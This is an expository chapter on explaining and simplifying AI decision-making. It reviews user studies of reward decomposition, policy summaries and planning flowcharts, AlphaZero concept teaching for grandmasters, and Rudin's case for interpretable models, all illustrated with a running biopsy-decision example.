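Reward decomposition compares two actions at one moment. A person may instead want to compare complete plans, such as two routes through a building. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a way to explain the plans of a delivery robot that has to be quick, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. The robot has a map and the probability of colliding on each stretch, so it can calculate the best plan without trial and error. It gives each goal a weight and minimises the weighted sum of the costs.

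To explain its plan, the robot takes each goal in turn and looks for alternatives that would do better on it. It considers only plans that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another, and it requires a minimum improvement so that the alternatives differ noticeably from the original plan. It then fills in a sentence template. For the biopsy decision, the result would be something like: "I could find 65 cases in 100 patients instead of 45 by doing a biopsy at once. However, this would mean 50 more biopsies. I decided against it because the extra cases are not worth the extra biopsies." The last sentence states the value judgement openly, so a patient can dispute it, but gives no argument for it.

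Sukkerd and colleagues tested these explanations with 99 people recruited online. They gave each person a list of prices, such as $1 for every second of travel, and asked whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities, so its plan was not the best. Everyone saw the plan and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw the explanation, with one to three alternative plans.

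The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The probability of a correct answer rose by less than the factor of 3.8 that Sukkerd and colleagues describe in their discussion. For a typical participant and question, their statistical model implies an increase from about 68% to 89% when the robot's priorities matched the person's, and from about 44% to 75% when they did not. The second increase matters more in practice, because without an explanation most people failed to notice that the robot had the wrong priorities.

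The task suited the explanations well because participants had already shown that they could apply a list of prices. They could therefore work out the cost of each alternative and see whether it beat the robot's plan. The experiment shows that people make good use of relevant alternatives when their priorities are clear. Patients often do not know how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one more case, so the comparison would be harder for them.

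### Reward bars and what people learn from them

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. Two of the researchers had helped develop the method. Participants watched an agent control a tank in a simple game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of the objects on a map divided into four quarters. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when its own side was damaged.

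The first of four groups saw only the game and the agent's decisions. The second also saw saliency maps, which use brightness to show how much the agent's estimates depend on each object. The third saw bars showing the six parts of the reward for every possible action, and the fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At each decision point, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received.

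Afterwards, the participants described in their own words how the agent worked. The researchers scored the descriptions on four ideas, each worth a quarter of the marks: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for finer points and deducted a little for misconceptions.

Only the group that saw both maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, participants who had seen bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086). But both combined groups include the people who saw maps and bars together, so the comparison cannot show whether bars would be enough without maps. People who saw bars also reported significantly more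 mental effort than those who saw only maps.

The prediction results were less encouraging. At three decision points, the people who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw none did best. Some participants tried to take account of all 24 bars on the screen and the five maps for each bar, while people without explanations used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". At four other points, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. No group clearly improved over the 14 decisions.

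The bars did help people predict one surprising habit. The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city. At the three decisions with enemy tanks, both groups with bars predicted the agent's choices better than both groups without them. The bars showed that destroying a fort would score more points, which people could not easily guess from the map. Even so, 77% of all participants were wrong at one of these decisions.

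The bars also revealed an error in the agent's estimates. During training, the agent sometimes chose actions at random and hit its own side, and its learning method included these accidents in the action values. After training, it stopped acting at random but still predicted heavy losses from friendly fire. Only eight of the roughly sixty participants who saw the bars noticed this "paranoia", as the researchers called it, and nobody noticed it without the bars.

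### Adding a summary of the agent's behaviour

People may learn little about what the agent will do elsewhere from an explanation of one decision. Some researchers turn whole policies into flowcharts, but a simpler approach is to show the agent in a few well-chosen situations. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combines reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS, which selects the situations where the agent's choice matters most. The original version of HIGHLIGHTS measures this by the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. In the biopsy example, it would choose a patient with both findings, where the gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, over a patient with only x1, where the gap is 0.1.

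Septon and colleagues ran two online studies, one with a driving game (127 participants after screening) and one with Pacman (159). They trained agents with different priorities. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. Participants said which of two goals an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them. Some saw situations selected by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw a random selection. Within each group, some saw short videos and others saw still images with reward bars.

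Reward bars improved the answers in both games, whether HIGHLIGHTS selected the situations or they were selected at random. HIGHLIGHTS improved the answers only in Pacman, and only for people without bars. Overall, combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS was no better than using bars with randomly selected situations, though the combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For the driving agent that valued speed slightly above changing lanes, the success rates were 55% with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 44% with bars alone, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with neither. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap widely, so the difference could easily be chance.

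Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have been too well suited to their task. To decide whether an agent prefers speed or changing lanes, a person can compare the bars labelled "speed up" and "change lane". Participants in Anderson and colleagues' experiment had to predict the agent's next move, which required applying the information in the bars to a new situation, and the bars helped much less consistently.

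Septon and colleagues trained their agents with the earlier method that Juozapaitis and colleagues had criticised, which estimates each part of the reward without regard to the others. The bars correctly showed the numbers that the agents added up to choose an action, but not necessarily the rewards the agents would go on to receive. This matters little for judging priorities, but it would matter to a patient who wanted to know what to expect from a treatment.

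### Newer experiments

A more recent study gives further reason to doubt that people can work out an agent's aims from expected rewards alone. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Pacman agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

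| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and graph of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Showing expected rewards mainly helped people identify the agent that was trying to lose a life, which they did 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three, people did little better than guessing. The graph showed when rewards would come but not what they were for, whereas the bars in Septon and colleagues' studies had names. The studies differ in other ways too, but the names probably explain much of why the bars produced better results.

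People's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to whether it had worked. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well participants thought they understood an explanation and how often they were right. When the explanation was the sentence describing the next action, the more confident answers were less accurate. In Septon and colleagues' driving study, reward bars improved people's answers but did not make people more confident or satisfied.

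The success of the videos suggests that people recognise a goal more easily from what an agent does next than from numbers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that explain an agent's choice by the states it expects to reach and 10 that use expected rewards. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) explains the behaviour of teams of agents that act without central control, including how their tasks depend on each other and which events are certain or uncertain. People correctly answered more questions about what would happen with these explanations than with ones that treated each agent separately.

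*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) draws graphs of how quantities in a strategy game affect each other, such as the numbers of each side's soldiers and buildings. Experts who tried the graphs found them useful for inspecting an agent's strategy. However, this was a small exploratory study of opinions, and the results of Towers and colleagues show why opinions are not enough to establish that an explanation is useful.

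### Who chooses the names?

Reward decomposition works only if someone has divided the reward into meaningful parts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the designer does this before the agent starts learning. This is easy in games, which already award points for separate events. A hospital would have to choose what to count, and different choices can give different explanations of the same decision.

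For example, the biopsy rewards could instead start from 0.5 for every patient, with 0.5 added for a biopsy that finds the disease and 0.5 subtracted for one that does not. Every outcome is worth the same as before, and testing first is still better by 0.03. But the differences are now −0.10 for disease found, +0.15 for needless biopsies avoided and −0.02 for the test. The first version counted all 50 avoided biopsies as a benefit, including those of the 20 patients who were ill, while the second counts only the reduction in needless biopsies, from 35 to 5 in every 100 patients. Both versions are faithful, but a patient might find the recommendation more acceptable after hearing the second.

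The parts may also fail to match what people care about. In the moon-landing game, the designers had added small rewards for approaching the landing pad and slowing down, to help the agent learn. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that these rewards governed almost all of its decisions, even near the ground, where they expected the risk of crashing to matter most. A developer needs to know this, since the agent is supposed to land safely. A passenger who asked why the engine had fired would get an answer about speed and distance, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had weighed the danger of a crash.

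Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which parts of the reward make sense to them and building the agent around the answers. Designers would have to ask before training, because an agent that has learned only a single total cannot split it into parts when a patient asks. Zhang and colleagues avoid splitting the reward, but they too rely on experts to name the quantities in their graphs in advance.

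## Can a learned strategy be rewritten as steps that people can follow themselves?

In the cases so far, a program made the decision and people received an explanation afterwards. Researchers can also use a program to find a good strategy and then teach it to people, who make the decisions themselves. The rule "biopsy if both findings are present" is one such strategy. Most learned policies are far too complicated to remember, so researchers need a simpler version that works almost as well.

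### Counting the cost of thinking

A strategy that leads to perfect decisions may take too long or demand too much attention. *Resource-rationality* is the idea that people should make the best possible use of their limited time and mental capacity. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, define the value of a strategy as

value of a strategy = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and effort it takes

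A strategy is resource-rational if it has the highest value among all the strategies that the person is able to carry out.

Suppose the physician doesn't yet know whether a patient has x1 or x2, and checking for either finding lowers utility by 0.02. If she always checks for both and does a biopsy when both are present, her decisions have an expected utility of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60. Subtracting 0.04 for the two checks leaves 0.56. But a patient without x1 should not have a biopsy, whatever the second check shows. If she checks for x1 first and stops when it is absent, she makes the same decisions but needs the second check for only half her patients, so the net expected utility rises to 0.57.

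Now suppose checking for x2 costs 0.06. The value of the same strategy falls to 0.55, while doing a biopsy on everyone with x1, without checking for x2, has a value of 0.555. This second strategy leads to worse decisions, but the savings on checks outweigh that loss.

To find the best strategy by computer, researchers describe the problem as a *metalevel Markov decision process*. Its states are the decision-maker's beliefs and its actions are steps of thinking or gathering information, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has states that describe the world and actions that change it. Each step of thinking or gathering information has a negative reward. The decision-maker can also choose to stop, and the reward for stopping is the expected utility of the best decision given their beliefs at that point.

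The biopsy problem has nine belief states, because each of the two findings can be present, absent or unknown. For a patient with x1, checking for x2 raises the expected utility from 0.65 to 0.68 after subtracting the cost of the check, so the physician should do it. For a patient without x1, the check can't change the decision, so she should stop.

With nine belief states, we can find the best policy by hand. A computer can solve larger problems exactly by working backwards from the final decisions, or approximately by trial and error. When Skirzyński and colleagues wrote their paper, standard methods could not handle realistic problems with more than 20 to 30 pieces of information. Even when a method succeeds, the resulting policy covers millions of belief states, so nobody could learn it.

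### A planning game

Skirzyński and colleagues used a game in which a monkey climbs a tree with three branches. Each branch has one place at the first step, one at the second and two at the third, so there are twelve places and six possible paths. Every place hides a reward or a loss. The player can click on places to reveal what they hide, for $1 each, and then chooses a path and collects everything along it. Planning a road trip is similar, since people look up some destinations before choosing a route.

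There were three versions of the game. In one, the rewards vary most at the last step:

- first step: −4, −2, 2 or 4
- second step: −8, −4, 4 or 8
- third step: −48, −24, 24 or 48

The four values at each step are equally likely. Another version reverses the order, so the rewards of up to 48 come at the first step. In the remaining version, every place holds −10, −5, 5 or 10.

Skirzyński and colleagues put the number of belief states at over 16 million, which is the number of ways to fill twelve places with four values. But each place can also be hidden, so the total is about 244 million. They calculated the best policy for each version exactly.

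### From a policy to a flowchart

Researchers had already found ways to rewrite trained policies as decision trees or short programs. Skirzyński and colleagues mention a 2018 method by Verma and colleagues that imitates a neural network with a program of if-then-else rules, which can drive a simulated racing car. In that case a computer runs the program. Skirzyński and colleagues also wanted *people* to be able to carry out the result, so it had to be very short. Their algorithm, AI-Interpret, works as follows:

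1. Run the policy on 64 simulated games, and record each click along with what the player knew at that moment.
2. Describe every click by the answers to 14,206 yes-or-no questions, called predicates. One asks whether the place is at the highest level that still has hidden places. Another asks whether the last reward seen was a 48.
3. Put clicks with similar answers into the same cluster. There were 18 clusters in two versions of the game and 23 in the other. Ignore clusters with fewer than 2.5% of the clicks.
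4. Score each cluster by how well a logical formula can describe it and by its share of all the clicks.
5. Search for a formula that accepts the policy's clicks and rejects worse ones that were available at the same moment. The algorithm fits a decision tree, turns each path that ends in "click" into a list of conditions joined by "and", and joins the lists by "or". It starts with lists of one condition and goes up to five.
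6. Play 100,000 simulated games with each formula. If several formulas score about equally well, keep the one with the fewest predicates. Accept it if it earns at least 70% of the original policy's reward.
7. If no formula is good enough, remove the cluster with the lowest score and go back to step 5.

Step 7 lets the algorithm discard behaviour that it can't describe simply. A policy may do something odd in a rare situation, and a formula that covered it would be long or impossible to find. Across twelve test problems, AI-Interpret found a formula in all 120 runs. The method it builds on, which has to account for all the clicks, succeeded in about a quarter of its runs. Discarding clicks at random succeeded in about a third, so it matters which clicks are discarded.

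This also means the final rule may explain the original policy poorly. On average, the rules were based on only 59% of the recorded clicks. The algorithm tests a rule by how much reward it earns, not by whether it agrees with the policy on every click. The flowchart could therefore mislead a developer who wants to know why the policy made a particular click, though this matters little to someone who only wants to play well.

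### How good is the rule?

For the version with the largest rewards at the last step, the flowchart amounts to looking at the six end places one at a time, stopping as soon as you find a +48, and taking the best path you have seen.

Each end place has a 1/4 chance of holding +48. The chance of finding none in six clicks is (3/4)^6, or 18%, so the player finds one 82% of the time. The expected number of clicks is

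1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + (3/4)³ + (3/4)⁴ + (3/4)⁵ = 3.3

A +24 is already a good result, but the next click has a 1/4 chance of improving it by 24. That is an average gain of 6 points for a deduction of only 1, so the player should continue.

The flowchart scores 39.17 on average, compared with 39.68 for stopping after the six end places and 39.97 for the best possible policy. Its question is whether a place is at the highest level *among the places still hidden*, so when all six ends are open and none shows +48, a player who follows it literally goes on to open the six inner places. Those clicks take 6 points off the score, and the better choice of path adds only about 3.

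When the largest rewards come at the first step, the flowchart has players open all three first places and then move. This scores 28.47, compared with 30.14 for the best policy. Stopping early after finding a +48 would raise the score to about 29.2. But the algorithm favors a shorter rule unless the longer one gains more than 2.5% of the best policy's reward, and here the gain is about 2.4%. The user sets this tolerance, and a slightly smaller one would have favored the longer rule.

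No simple strategy works as well in the third version. Under the rule for this version, players look at places in the first two steps, always on the path that seems best so far, until they find a +10. They then look at the two end places above it. If the best path runs through the +10, they stop. If not, they go back to the lower places. The rule scores 7.03 out of a possible 9.33, or 75%, only a little above the algorithm's minimum.

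### What people still had to do by hand

For this game, the researchers had to devise 41 basic predicates and a grammar that combined them into the full set of 14,206. If they had left out an important idea, the algorithm could not have put it into a rule. A hospital would need new predicates, such as "x1 is present" and "nobody has checked for x2", and somebody would have to know which facts might matter.

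The output was a logical formula, which the researchers translated into plain questions by hand. For example, one predicate became "Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?" They then revised the wording based on which phrases people preferred in pilot studies. The experiments therefore tested flowcharts that the researchers had partly written.

### Did the flowcharts help?

In the first three experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues recruited people online and randomly gave half of them a flowchart for one version of the game. Everyone then played ten games. The researchers excluded people who never clicked or who repeatedly failed a quiz on the instructions, which left 157, 146 and 119 participants. The table compares their average scores with those of the flowchart and the best policy. People's scores exclude luck from places they had not opened.

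| Largest rewards | Best policy | Flowchart followed exactly | People with flowchart | People without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 39.97 | 39.17 | 34.47 | 28.41 |
| First step | 30.14 | 28.47 | 24.02 | 22.75 |
| Equal at all steps | 9.33 | 7.03 | 5.95 | 4.17 |

The improvement was statistically significant when the largest rewards came last and when all steps were equal (p < 0.001 in both), but not when the largest rewards came first (p = 0.14). Most people already look at the nearest rewards first, which is the right strategy in that version, so a flowchart could add little.

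Scores fell both because the strategy was simplified and because people did not follow the simplified rule perfectly. When the largest rewards came last, simplification lowered the score by only 0.8 points, but people fell another 4.7 points short of the flowchart. An even simpler rule would not have helped much there, because the flowchart was already short and close to the best policy. In the version with equal rewards, simplification lowered the score by 2.3 points and imperfect use by only 1.1. Participants in that version had much more practice (the experiment took 51 minutes on average, compared with about ten for the others) and answered the flowchart's questions one at a time.

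The researchers also measured *click agreement*, the share of a person's clicks that the flowchart would allow, with a penalty for making too few. The flowcharts raised the median from 47% to 74%, from 45% to 66% and from 34% to 54% in the three experiments. Skirzyński and colleagues take this as a measure of how well people understood the strategy. But they told the flowchart group to follow the flowchart and paid them a bonus for doing so, while they paid the other group for its score, which gave that group no reason to imitate a flowchart. Even with the bonus, fewer than half of the flowchart group in each experiment agreed with the flowchart on more than 80% of their clicks.

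The scores are more convincing evidence. People with flowcharts scored higher in two of the three games even though nobody paid them for their score. The experiments do not show how many people would use a flowchart if they were free to ignore it.

The fourth experiment compared flowcharts with feedback, using all three versions of the game and 440 participants. After choosing a path, people in the feedback group learned whether their first move had been the best one. If not, they read a message such as "You should have moved left!" and had to wait, with longer waits for worse mistakes. The median score per game was 20.10 with flowcharts and 14.25 with feedback, but these figures combine games with very different maximum scores. In the separate results, flowcharts were significantly better when the largest rewards came last and when all steps were equal, but there was no sign of a difference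 when the largest rewards came first (p = 0.94).

Skirzyński and colleagues describe this feedback as the usual way of training people, but it was a weak way to teach because it did not include which places to look at. A player who had searched sensibly and been unlucky received the same criticism as one who had guessed. Lieder's group had already built computer tutors that give feedback on *how* people plan, and comparing against those would have been a harder test.

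### From flowcharts to instructions

This kind of flowchart is awkward to use because it only shows whether a particular place is worth opening. The player has to pick a place, answer the questions about it, and perhaps repeat this for several places. Skirzyński and colleagues expected people to do better with a program that specifies what to do next. For the game with the largest rewards at the end, it could read: "Open the end places one at a time. Stop when you find a 48 or have opened all six. Take the best path." These instructions also avoid the pointless clicks on the inner places.

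Lieder's group used a similar approach to study the strategies people already have. The method in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) uses people's recorded clicks in such games to describe their strategies as step-by-step procedures. Researchers still have to set up its vocabulary of predicates in advance. The descriptions are meant for scientists, but a teacher could use one to find the step where someone's strategy goes wrong.

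Skirzyński and colleagues hoped to extend their approach to purchases, hiring, investing and medical diagnosis. They sketch a choice between investments that differ in returns, charges and how long the money is locked in. If returns have the largest weight, an investor can check those first, rule out the poor options, and look at the charges and terms of only the best one. This saves effort, but the weights must reflect what the investor wants, and earlier examples showed that such weights are hard to determine. A strategy built on the wrong weights would lead the investor to the wrong choice.

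### Teaching chess grandmasters

A flowchart can only use predicates that someone provides, so it can't express an idea for which people have no words. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind that became stronger than any human by playing against itself, may have such ideas in its neural network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the network's internal numbers correspond closely to many human chess concepts, although nobody had taught it any. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

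AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead at many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. Let z be the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for a position. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step of the continuations, where v · z means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up. The idea is that v picks out something that AlphaZero is trying to increase. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Any position that satisfies the same inequalities can then serve as an example of the concept.

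Many of these lists were useless or already familiar to people. To filter them, the researchers trained an early version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples. They kept only concepts on which this early version had initially agreed with the finished program less than 20% of the time, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

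In the lessons, each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The player then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

Together, the four players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% afterwards. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

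Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample was small. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too low. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and the usual calculation then gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but it is much less certain than reported.

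The experiment also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for strange moves, although they think this is less likely for people who search for unusual ideas professionally. They had a better comparison for the student program, which learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from examples of a concept. Testing grandmasters with random positions too would show whether the choice of examples mattered for them.

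### Does following a strategy mean understanding it?

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it to another square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The seemingly wasted move helps White because the advanced pawn weakens the protection of Black's king. White can later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position, whereas the sacrifice would lose without that weakness. A player who copied the bishop's moves without understanding their purpose would not know when to use them again.

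Solving new puzzles is therefore better evidence of understanding than repeating old ones. The grandmasters had to recognise an idea in an unfamiliar position, without a written rule to consult. A person can still do that without being able to say what the idea is. Even Schut and colleagues found it hard to state what the puzzles based on one concept had in common.

The monkey game provides weaker evidence. In every test game, people had either the whole flowchart or its questions, one at a time, to guide them. The possible rewards and the price of a click also stayed the same across test games. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that flowcharts could help people apply a strategy in everyday life because they state it in general terms. They did not test this, and the flowchart for the game with the largest rewards at the end is not very general, since it has players stop when they find a 48.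 If the largest reward were 100, players might never find a 48, or might stop at one too soon.

A change in price would also cause problems for someone who follows the rule without knowing the reason for it. If each click cost $10 instead of $1, someone who knows the reason would see that another click after a +24 is still worth only 6 points on average, and would stop. Stopping at the first positive reward would score about 15 points per game. Someone who kept looking for a +48 would score about 10, even if they stopped after the six end places.

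Many people will never face such a change, and a rule that works may be enough for them. A physician in a hurry may reasonably prefer three steps she can remember to a full account of the model. A rule also lets colleagues check whether she followed it, which is one reason to use a small model learned directly from data.

But the rule "check for x1, then x2, and biopsy if both are present" leaves out how good or bad each outcome is. For a patient who values having no biopsy at 0.15 instead of 0.5, the right policy is to biopsy if *either* finding is present. A physician who has learned only the steps would follow them correctly and give this patient the wrong advice. If she also knows that the steps assume a threshold of 0.5, she can see that they don't suit this patient.

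## When is a simple model better than an explanation of a complex one?

A physician could use a model that is small enough to apply by hand but still gives each patient's risk, instead of memorising a rule that suits only some patients. If that model predicts as well as a complex one, the clinic does not need the complex one or a post hoc explanation of it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that simple models usually do predict as well.

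### The argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a *black box* if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Her argument runs as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation cannot match a complex model on every case. If it did, we could use the explanation and throw the model away.
2. On tabular data, where each case is a row of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones.
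3. High-stakes decisions should therefore rest on simple models, because a complex one brings the risk of a false explanation and usually no gain in accuracy.

Suppose a simple model imitates a complex one and agrees with it on 90% of cases. It explains the other 10% wrongly, and users do not know which cases those are. Even where the two models agree, they may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race to the COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simple model could have used race even if COMPAS did not.

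A hospital can measure a black box's accuracy on new patients without any explanation, so Rudin's further conclusion that people who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box does not follow. A local explanation can also be exact without reproducing the whole model, as it was for the patient with only x1. Rudin's premise is strongest against explanations that try to imitate a whole model.

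For the second premise, Rudin compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three rules that a program learned from data:

- predict an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- predict an arrest if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar error rates. The similarity is a good argument against paying for a secret score, but it is weak evidence about complex learned models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin herself thinks people could interpret COMPAS if its owner published it.

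In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and her own team won a prize with one. In an earlier project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

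Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of facts wrongly, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. With three entries, the chance is 3%.

### How a program learns a small model

The three arrest rules look like something a person might have made up, but a program called CORELS chose them by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

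The model's size can be the number of rules or conditions. The number λ sets how much accuracy we would give up to make the model smaller. If λ is 0.01, an extra condition has to remove at least one error per 100 cases.

In the biopsy example, an error is either a biopsy on a healthy patient or no biopsy on an ill one.

| Rule | Conditions | Errors | Total if λ = 0.02 | Total if λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
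| Never do a biopsy | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Biopsy if x1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Biopsy if x1 and x2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

With the small penalty, the program would choose the two-condition rule, and with the large one it would choose "biopsy if x1". Counting all errors equally is right only for a threshold of 50%. For the doctor with a threshold of 10%, each missed cancer would have to count as much as nine unnecessary biopsies.

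Older methods for learning decision trees add one condition at a time, choosing whatever helps most at that moment, and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. An exact search finds the model with the lowest possible total. There are far too many models to try each one, so the search uses mathematical proofs to rule out large groups of them at once. Suppose λ is 0.10 and a tree begins by checking x1. If no patient without x1 has a biopsy, this group contributes 0.075 to the errors. Dividing the group further would add at least 0.10 to the total for the extra condition and remove at most 0.075 in errors, so the search can skip all the trees that do so.

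CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. A program called GOSDT searches for optimal decision trees in a similar way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares GOSDT with other methods.

*Scoring systems* give each feature a small whole number of points and convert the total into a risk. Physicians have designed hundreds by hand, but doing it well is difficult. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding and removing features and rounding their points before a program called RiskSLIM helped him finish. RiskSLIM considers points from −10 to 10, penalises each feature it uses, and penalises wrong predictions most heavily when they are confident.

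A scoring system for the biopsy could give 2 points for x1 and 1 point for x2:

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of disease | 10% | 20% | 40% | 90% |

With the original utilities, the physician does a biopsy at 3 points. For the patient who values having no biopsy at 0.15, the threshold is 15%, so the physician does one at 1 point or more. She can treat both patients correctly with the same small card.

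These risks are exact because each total belongs to only one group of patients. RiskSLIM instead calculates the risk from a fixed S-shaped curve. If λ is small, the best whole-number points would then be 3 for x1 and 2 for x2, and a patient with only x1 would get a risk of 50% instead of 40%, because the curve cannot fully match the jump in risk when both findings are present.

### Many models that are almost equally good

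Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. For most datasets, many different models have nearly the same accuracy. These models form a *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes some simple models.

Chance strongly affects which rule looks better in the clinic's records. Suppose the records cover 100 patients, of whom 25 have only x1. The rules "biopsy if x1" and "biopsy if x1 and x2" disagree only about these 25. If each has a 40% risk of being ill, about 10 of them should be ill, and the two-condition rule makes fewer errors. But there is a 15% chance that 13 or more are ill, and then "biopsy if x1" looks better in the records even though it is the worse rule.

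In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin argues that noise in the data forces people to use less complex types of model, and that more of the models of such a type then appear about equally good. Rudin also argues that a good complex model often has a simpler one close to it, much as a smooth curve can stay close to a wiggly one. The argument depends on the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally good, being large, which is not true of every dataset.

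Where the set of good models is large, people can choose the one that suits them. The clinic might pick one that uses cheap tests, or one that treats men and women alike. Until recently this was hardly practical, because finding all the good models took enormous time and memory, even for small decision trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that is orders of magnitude faster and regularly finds almost the whole set. *VAR* (2025) describes visual tools, such as TimberTrek for decision trees, that help people browse such a set and weigh simplicity against fairness.

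This freedom makes any single explanation less meaningful. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) reports that the importance of a feature can vary substantially between types of model that predict about equally well. The choice of model can also change the decision for an individual. A patient with only x1 would have a biopsy under one of the two rules above but not the other. If the clinic's records don't show which rule is better, "you have x1 but not x2" is a faithful explanation of the decision not to do a biopsy, but it leaves out that the clinic could just as reasonably have chosen the rule that recommends one.

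### When simple models fall short

Images are the obvious difficulty for Rudin, since no short rule about individual pixels will identify a bird. Her answer is a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those in training pictures of that species. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. But users cannot follow how the neural network measures resemblance, so they get a truthful outline of the calculation rather than a model they could work through themselves. Text poses a similar problem because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

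Some recent models for tabular data are interpretable only in this weaker sense. The method in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) bases each prediction on known cases and shows the weight given to each. Across 55 datasets, its three versions averaged 82.8% to 82.9% accuracy, within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable neural network. A physician could see which earlier patients counted most, but the weights come from comparing long lists of numbers that a neural network produces.

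Small models can also take a lot of time to build. Rudin accepts this, but argues that in high-stakes decisions avoiding a flawed model is worth the analyst's time. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train. In the 79 datasets that involved sorting cases into two classes, no method was consistently best and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would do best, so an organisation may have to try several.

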